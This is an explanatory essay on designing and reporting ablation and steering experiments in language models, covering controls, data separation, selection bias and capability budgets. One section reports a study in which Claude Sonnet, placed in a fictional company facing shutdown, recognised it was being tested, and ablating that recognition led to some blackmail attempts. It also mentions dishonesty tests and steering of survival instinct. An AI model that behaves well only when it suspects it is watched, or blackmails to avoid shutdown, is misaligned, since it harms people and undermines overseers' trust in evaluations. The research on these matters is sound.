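Ablating each set of neurons lowered scores more in its own domain than it could have in any other. Language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning tasks must also have lost more from their own neurons than from any other set. Language tasks, for example, lost 19.6 points when the researchers ablated language neurons, and can't have lost more than 10.8 from any other set. This is less certain for social reasoning, which lost only 5.6 points from its own neurons and, given the averages, could have lost up to 10.8 from the neurons for physical reasoning. The full matrix of sixteen cells would show whether it did, which is a good reason to publish the cells as well as the averages.

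The two studies mostly don't conflict, because they ablate parts of very different sizes. If some neurons in an MLP block serve language and others serve arithmetic, ablating the whole block will harm both. Both studies found specific effects at the level of neurons.

Li and Subramani asked whether one task's circuit differs from another's, while Han and colleagues tested whether neurons chosen for one task also matter for related tasks. If addition and subtraction share the same neurons, the specificity gap between them will be close to zero, and the domain will look highly modular. A small gap can mean either that the components are used for all tasks or only that the comparison tasks were too similar. A matrix with several tasks from each of several domains can distinguish these cases.

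The inconsistency between examples is harder to reconcile, because if each example leads to different neurons, it isn't obvious why a set chosen for one task should generalise to others. Each example may use some neurons that the whole domain shares and many that are specific to it, so that ranking neurons over a whole task picks out the shared ones. Researchers could test this by choosing the neurons twice, from separate halves of the examples. If the two sets overlapped little but had similar effects on the whole domain, that would suggest that many neurons are interchangeable. If the effects differed too, the modules would depend heavily on which examples the researchers used.

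### Open-ended behaviour and the right comparison task

Comparison tasks matter even more when an experiment targets a way of talking, because there are no correct answers to count. Gurnee and colleagues ablated the J-space in Claude models and asked them to narrate their stream of consciousness. Another language model judged whether the responses used the language of experience. The ablated models still wrote fluently but described themselves in a much more detached and mechanical way.

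The controls here were far better than in the fourteen-task experiment. The researchers took directions from other sources, such as the model's activations on unrelated text and the features of a sparse autoencoder. Like the J-space ablation, the controls reduced the activation along the directions that were most active at each token, and each change was exactly as large as the ablation's at the same layer and token. In the main experiment, these controls left the score close to normal.

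Results from two more tasks suggest that ablating the J-space reduces descriptions of experience in general, not only a model's descriptions of itself. When the researchers asked the models to imagine another person's experience, such as waiting by the phone for bad news, the language of experience disappeared in the same way. It also became less common in short stories, while the quality of the stories fell only slightly. Without these tasks, the researchers might have concluded that the J-space carries something special about how a model describes itself.

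Part of the effect may come from vocabulary. While the intact Sonnet narrated its thoughts, "thinking" was among the ten most active words at 58% of the positions and layers examined, and "feeling" at 17%. Removing the directions for such words could make a text sound more detached even if nothing else changed. The researchers have some evidence that the effect goes beyond vocabulary, from an ablation that doesn't target words directly. They switched off the 1% of attention heads that best carry J-space content from one token to another. This reproduced about a third of the drop, while switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers caused almost none.

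The result also holds only over a limited range of strengths. The researchers removed ten directions in the first third of the layers where the J-space is active, because stronger or later ablations tended to make the responses incoherent. In Haiku 4.5, the responses became incoherent before the style of the reports changed, so that model provides no evidence either way.

### Telling a change in behaviour from damage

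In safety research, an ablation can produce behaviour that the intact model never shows. Gurnee and colleagues placed Sonnet in a fictional company where it reads the staff's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. The J-space contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised a test. The researchers ablated the directions for 28 such tokens and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

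| | Intact model | After the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

If the 180 runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 5,000 experiments. But they come from only six prompts, and runs of the same prompt tend to give similar results, so the uncertainty is greater. The researchers conclude that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test. In most of the ablated runs, the model still refused to blackmail and explained that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation.

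Such coherent refusals make severe general damage unlikely, but they don't rule out subtler problems. Nanda suspects that the ablation may mainly stop the model from saying certain words. Once a model has written that it is being tested, that statement influences everything it writes afterwards. Preventing it could change the outcome even if the model still judged internally that it was being tested.

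He adds that some real effect is still likely, because the intact model never attempted blackmail, even when it didn't mention a test. The counts modestly support him. About 52 of the intact runs didn't mention a test, and none led to blackmail. After the ablation, about 175 runs didn't mention a test, and at most 13 of these led to blackmail. If the number was 13 and the runs were independent, a split this uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The comparison is also imperfect, because the model may have recognised the test without mentioning it.

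Each rival explanation calls for a different test:

| Rival explanation | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Any ablation of this size disturbs the model's judgement | Ablate 28 equally active directions for unrelated words | No blackmail |
| The ablation only stops the model from writing certain words | Forbid those 28 tokens in the output and leave the activations alone | No blackmail |
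| The ablation makes the model more willing to do harm in general | Use a scenario that the intact model takes to be real | The ablation makes no difference |
| The model no longer understands the situation | Ask it about the emails and the likely consequences of its actions | Correct answers |

The third test is particularly useful because the expected result is no change. If the ablation works by removing the model's recognition that it is being tested, it should have no effect where that recognition was already absent.

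Another experiment in the same study includes a control of this kind. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write an ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted its work and asked for one. Afterwards the model behaved more honestly even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" were more active in its J-space. The researchers then ablated the directions for these words in both the trained and the untrained model. If the ablation causes general damage, it should affect both models, but if it removes only what the training added, it should affect only the trained one.

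| Average dishonesty score (0 to 1) | Untrained | Untrained, ablated | Trained | Trained, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on a software bug that the model had made up | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Playing a role with secret instructions to deceive | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the first test, the ablation undid most of the improvement and left the untrained model's score unchanged, which is good evidence that the training worked through these directions. On the second, the trained model's score rose by 0.18 and the untrained model's by 0.10. Only the difference of 0.08 is specific to the trained model, about a quarter of the 0.33 it gained from training.

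## A full protocol, worked through

An experiment that covers several layers, strengths and tasks produces hundreds of scores. Picking the best combination and reporting its score overstates how well it works, because the top score is partly due to luck. Statisticians call this double dipping, because it uses the same data to choose a question and to answer it. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) traces concern about the practice back to the 1940s and finds it still common in neuroscience and genomics.

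Choosing the best of even a few candidates by test score can inflate that score. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) tested this with simple classifiers on datasets of many sizes. With one or two candidates the scores were not inflated, but from about five they were systematically too high, in large datasets as well as small ones. Part of the difference may be real improvement, since the selected classifier was compared with one picked at random. Still, a sweep over 32 layers has far more than five candidates.

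### Raj's protocol

Raj used separate data for each decision. The study is about steering, but most of its design carries over to ablation. It tests four instruction-tuned models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) on seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction, survival instinct, preferring immediate rewards, and coordinating with other AI systems. It uses MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene) to measure the capabilities that steering should preserve.

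| Decision | Data | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Build the direction | Pairs of opposite answers to the same question | 204 to 900 pairs |
| Choose the layer and measure the behavioural gain at each strength | Validation questions | 68 to 300 |
| Rule out strengths that cost too much | Selection sets of MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag | 1,500, 1,418 and 1,500 |
| Confirm the behavioural gain | Test questions | 68 to 300 |
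| Confirm the capabilities | Held-out sets of the same three benchmarks | 1,500, 1,172 and 1,500 |

The score for a behaviour is the probability the model gives to the answer that shows it, when only two answers are possible. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. At every layer, average the difference in activations between the two answers in each pair. Rescale the results so that all seven directions at a layer have the same length.
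2. Steer at every layer with α = −1 and α = +1, and find the layer where the two scores differ most.
3. Take the nine layers centred on that one and try α from −2 to +2 in steps of 0.5. At each layer, add the best gain from positive steering to the best gain from negative steering, and keep the layer with the highest sum.
4. At that layer, run the three capability benchmarks at every strength. Discard any strength at which the lower confidence bound on any benchmark shows a possible loss larger than the budget of 1, 3 or 5 points. From the rest, choose the strength with the largest behavioural gain, separately for each direction of steering.
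5. Freeze the layer and strength, and run the final tests. A setting survives if the lower bound on its behavioural gain is above zero and all three benchmarks stay within the budget. A setting that fails gets no replacement.

Suppose the gains at α = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 are 0.05, 0.09, 0.13 and 0.15, and the worst lower bounds on the benchmarks are −0.8, −1.6, −2.7 and −5.4 points. With a 1-point budget, the protocol selects α = 0.5. With a budget of 3 or 5 points, it selects α = 1.5, because α = 2 exceeds both budgets. α = 0 is always an option, so the result can also be that no useful steering is within the budget.

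### What survived

The best layers were in the middle of three models and later in the fourth. In the three models with 32 layers, Raj's procedure chose layers 11–13 (Llama 2), 12–16 (Llama 3.1) and 13–15 (Mistral), at fractional depths of 0.35 to 0.52. In Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, it chose layers 17–19, at depths of 0.63 to 0.70. Someone who copied the depth from Llama would therefore have steered Qwen2.5 too early.

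Four models, seven behaviours and two directions of steering make 56 combinations for each budget.

| Capability budget | Combinations with a nonzero strength | Survived both final tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Under the strictest budget, settings failed more often on capabilities than on behaviour. Of the 24 settings, 23 still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 stayed within the budget. With a budget of 3 points, 48 of 55 settings still changed the behaviour and 44 preserved capabilities.

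The same setting was often selected under more than one budget, leaving 109 distinct settings. Their mean behavioural gain was 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the test questions, so selection had hardly inflated the validation figure.

Three kinds of control, with 20 directions each per setting, had average gains close to zero. But a random direction is about as likely to push the behaviour one way as the other, so large effects can cancel out in the average. A better measure is how often the learned direction beat the 97.5th percentile of its controls. It did so in 105 of the 109 settings against random directions of equal length, in 92 against random directions matched on off-target KL, and in 79 against directions built from shuffled labels. Some of the shuffled directions probably overlapped with the learned one, as they did in SteerCheck. The effects are mostly specific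 to the learned directions, but the evidence is weaker for Llama 3.1, where the learned direction beat the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled controls in only 17 of 32 settings.

### What the protected tests missed

Raj then tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on tasks not used in the selection. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and more at higher strengths. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.2 points on average, although the three protected benchmarks had mostly stayed within 3 points. Those benchmarks only require the model to rank given answers, whereas GSM8K requires it to write a solution.

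Only 14 of the 56 combinations showed a statistically supported fall on GSM8K, but with 64 questions, the test doesn't show that the other 42 preserved the capability. If steering flips 20% of the answers, the standard error is √(0.2/64), or 5.6 points, so a fall would have to be about 11 points to be significant. The average fall across the combinations is better evidence than any single result, though all the combinations were tested on the same 64 questions, so an unrepresentative set would affect every result.

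The behavioural gains also transferred unevenly. When Raj built sycophancy directions from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, or the reverse, 14 of 16 conditions moved the right way and 9 did so clearly. Open-ended answers were harder still. Another language model scored them from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
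|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy could be steered both up and down. Steering in either direction raised the hallucination score, which looks more like general disturbance than control. Raj did not check the scores against human ratings and used only 24 prompts per behaviour, so small differences in this table mean little.

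Llama 3.1 was still generating text after 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts when steered away from refusal, and on 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. Raj removed these prompts, along with their unsteered versions, before calculating the scores in the table. They make up only 4% of all prompts, but more than a fifth of those in each of these two conditions.

### How far to trust the survival rates

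The low survival rate at 1 point may reflect the size of the benchmarks more than damage, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose an intervention flips 2% of the answers on each benchmark but causes no true loss. By the formula for the preservation test, it would stay within a 1-point budget 78% of the time on 1,500 questions and 68% of the time on the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge. If the three results are independent, it would pass all of them 41% of the time. The observed rate was 9 of 24, or 37.5%. With a 3-point budget, the same harmless intervention would almost never fail.

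The selection rule adds to the problem. It picks the allowed strength with the largest gain, which is often close to the limit of the budget, so a little random variation on new questions can put it over. An experimenter can leave some room by selecting with a budget of 2 points and confirming with 3.

Raj also chose the layer by behaviour alone and looked at capabilities only afterwards. A neighbouring layer with a slightly smaller gain might have harmed capabilities much less. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, found that the best strength depends on the layer. For some concepts many combinations of layer and strength work, while for others the useful range is so narrow that a small change in either ruins the result. Side effects also varied with depth in Raj's own measurements. Steering towards one behaviour changed the other six most at a fractional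 depth of about 0.42, by 0.036 on average compared with 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths tested. The protocol chose that depth most often. The survival rates therefore apply only to this search, and a joint search over layers and strengths might raise them.

### Adapting the protocol to ablation

The separation of data stays the same, but the signed strength grid does not apply because directional ablation has no positive and negative versions. Instead, the number of completely removed directions can vary, such as k = 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

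Selection also has a different goal in an ablation than in steering. The experimenter should choose the smallest k that passes the refit check, and only then measure how far performance on the target task falls. That drop is the result of the experiment, even if it is small. Choosing the largest effect within the budget makes sense in steering, but in an ablation it would favour settings that damage the target task for any reason, including reasons unrelated to the hypothesis.

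1. Write down the target task, the protected capabilities and their budgets, the token positions, the replacement value and the accuracy below which a new probe counts as having failed.
2. Find the directions at each candidate layer on the construction data.
3. On validation data, increase k at each layer until the refit check passes. If no k passes, the experiment can't show whether the model needs the target at that layer.
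4. Run the capability tests on the remaining combinations of layer and k, and discard those that break the budget. Also try a few random subspaces, because a k at which they do great damage is too large to be informative.
5. Freeze one combination, together with the control ablations and the rule for comparing them with the target.
6. On held-out data, repeat the refit check, measure the target drop with the planned replacement value and with a second one, run the controls and test the capabilities.

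If the layer with the largest target drop wins the selection, the controls need the same search over layers.

When examples are scarce, the experimenter can use one half of the data to choose the settings and the other to test them, then swap the halves, as Jalal-Kamali did with 100 requests. The experimenter should choose the layer again after the swap, since a layer chosen on all the data would be chosen partly on the test questions. McNemar's exact test suits such small samples because it counts only the answers that changed. In the first half of the requests, directional ablation stopped 12 clarifying questions and started none, which gives a p-value of 2 × 0.5¹², or 0.0005.

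**Two studies that set their plans in advance.** *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* followed a similar order with real ablations. The researchers published their plan before collecting data. It required a direction to distinguish answers the model kept from answers it gave up, with an AUROC of at least 0.70. They then removed the direction at all layers and measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer on held-out questions.

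| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in abandoned answers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778, passed | −4.8 points (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710, barely passed | +1.4 points (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632, failed | −2.1 points (−5.9 to +2.1) |

The researchers conclude that a direction has to pass comfortably before ablating it matters. Three models are limited evidence for such a rule, and the interval for the smallest model includes a drop as large as the one in Qwen2.5 7B. The plan called for an ablation in Qwen2.5 14B, which would have been a useful fourth case, but the researchers postponed it to save money and listed this among their deviations.

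Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied sign errors in mathematics, such as writing a minus where the solution needs a plus. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the direction and the criteria for success, recorded these in version control, and then scored 2,253 new cases once. The results met 23 of 29 criteria, and the paper reports all six misses. Subtracting the direction, a form of steering, corrected 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in Llama 3.3 70B on one of the two tasks. The same procedure corrected almost none in Phi-4, although the error arose just as clearly in its late layers. A setting confirmed in one model therefore needs to be confirmed again in the next.

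A frozen plan also helps when a result narrowly misses statistical significance. In Huang's first run, the heads chosen for copying seemed to matter more for copying than for arithmetic, with a p-value of 0.078. Huang had committed in advance to a single larger run, which gave a p-value of 0.274. Without that commitment, Huang could easily have reported the first result as a trend.

### Cutting the cost

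Most of the computation goes into capability tests on settings that will never matter. In a 32-layer model, testing Raj's eight nonzero strengths at every layer would require 256 settings. At 4,418 capability questions per setting, one behaviour would need about 1.13 million answers. Fixing the layer first leaves eight settings and about 35,000 answers. The two-stage search also reduces the number of settings tested for behaviour from 256 to 118. An ablation that keeps three layers with one k each needs about 13,000 capability answers.

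**Fewer layers.** Herbster and colleagues found the strongest steering effects in the middle layers and suggest concentrating the search there, with a small test set. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, ranked layers by how well the construction data separate along the steering direction:

d′ = |mean of positive examples − mean of negative examples| / standard deviation within the groups

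If the means are 6 units apart and the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 3. The ranking takes no extra runs of the model. On multiple-choice questions, steering only at the three highest-ranked layers took 15 runs instead of 110 and gave a median of 97% of the best gain. One exception was Gemma 2 9B on the hallucination questions, which went from 32% to 76% at the layers this method chose but reached 96% at the best layer. The shortcut is riskier for ablation, because d′ measures how readable the target is, and in Jiang's pretrained models the most readable layer was often not the one where ablation did the most damage. An experimenter who uses it should also test a few layers spread over the rest of the model.

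**Fewer questions.** A random subset of a benchmark is enough to rule out settings where performance collapses. The final test needs the full set, because small random subsets have high variance (*Are We Testing Too Much?*, 2026). Some methods use other models' past answers to choose a few representative questions. These methods may work poorly here, because an ablated model can fail in ways that ordinary models don't.

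**Stopping early.** Checking the results after every batch and stopping when they look good is another form of double dipping. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often the experimenter looks. To estimate a score between 0 and 1 to within 3 points, the simplest confidence sequence takes about 12,800 questions, while a comparable interval with a sample size fixed in advance takes about 2,050. In Asiaee's experiments, a version that adapts to the variance in the data needed 10 to 30 times fewer samples than the simplest one, but part of that reduction only offsets the extra questions that repeated checking requires. The adaptive version should work best when few answers change, as in a capability test that goes well.

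**Controls with fewer runs.** Huang ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads once, then drew 1,000 random sets of five from the stored results with no further runs. This works because the measure was the average effect of ablating five heads one at a time. If the experiment ablates all five together, each control set needs its own run.

### An invented example

The model, data and results in this example are invented. An experimenter believes that a small subspace of a 32-layer model's activations encodes whether a subject is singular or plural, and that the model uses this subspace to choose between "is" and "are" but doesn't need it for general knowledge or mathematics.

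The plan allows each of the two capabilities to drop by at most 3 points. A new probe must score at most 55%, where guessing gives 50%. The drop in verb accuracy must have a p-value of at most 0.05 against 99 control subspaces that change the activations by the same amount.

The refit check passes on the validation sentences with 24 directions removed at layer 11, 16 at layer 14 and 32 at layer 18. Only the layer 14 ablation stays within both budgets on the selection questions, so the experimenter fixes the settings at layer 14 and k = 16, then runs the final tests.

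| Test | Requirement | Selection data | Held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| New probe | At most 55% | 53% | 54% |
| Verb accuracy, 92% before the ablation | p at most 0.05 | 61% | 63%, p = 0.01 |
| Knowledge, 1,500 questions | Lower bound above −3.0 | −0.4 (−1.7) | −0.8 (−2.1) |
| Mathematics, 1,000 problems | Lower bound above −3.0 | −0.7 (−2.5) | **−1.8 (−3.7)** |

(Capability results are changes in percentage points, with the lower 95% bound in brackets.)

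The ablation fails the mathematics check. On the held-out problems, 56 answers changed from right to wrong and 38 from wrong to right, so accuracy could have fallen by as much as 3.7 points.

Pooling the selection and held-out problems would bias the estimate in favour of layer 14, because the experimenter chose that layer partly for its good mathematics score on the selection problems, which make up half of the pooled data. The pooled change of −1.25 points, with a lower bound of −2.6, is therefore not good evidence that the loss is within the budget. The experimenter could also try k = 12, but would then be using the held-out data to choose a setting and would need a new set to confirm the choice.

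The model needs this information, in linear form at layer 14, to choose the verb in these sentences. With the information ablated, it lost 29 of its 42 points above guessing, and none of the 99 controls did as much damage. The test hasn't confirmed that mathematics survives, because the interval runs from −3.7 to +0.1 points and so includes losses of more than 3 points. It also includes zero, so the test hasn't shown real damage either. If the true loss is 1.8 points, the experimenter would need about 5,100 new problems for an 80% chance of confirming that it is below 3.

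### What a paper should report

- **The intervention:** the ablated part, layers, token positions, replacement value, α and k. Numerical precision belongs here too, since in the capitulation study lower precision alone changed about one label in ten.
- **The search:** every layer and strength tried, which data decided each choice, and the full curves as well as the chosen point.
- **The refit check:** the new probe's accuracy on held-out texts, next to the original probe's and chance.
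- **The target drop:** its confidence interval, the result with a second replacement value, and the effect of every control, with how closely each matched the target in strength.
- **Each protected capability:** the score before the ablation, the change with its interval, the budget, and the number of unreadable or unending answers in both runs.
- **The plan:** what the experimenter fixed before seeing the final data, every departure from it, and every setting that failed.
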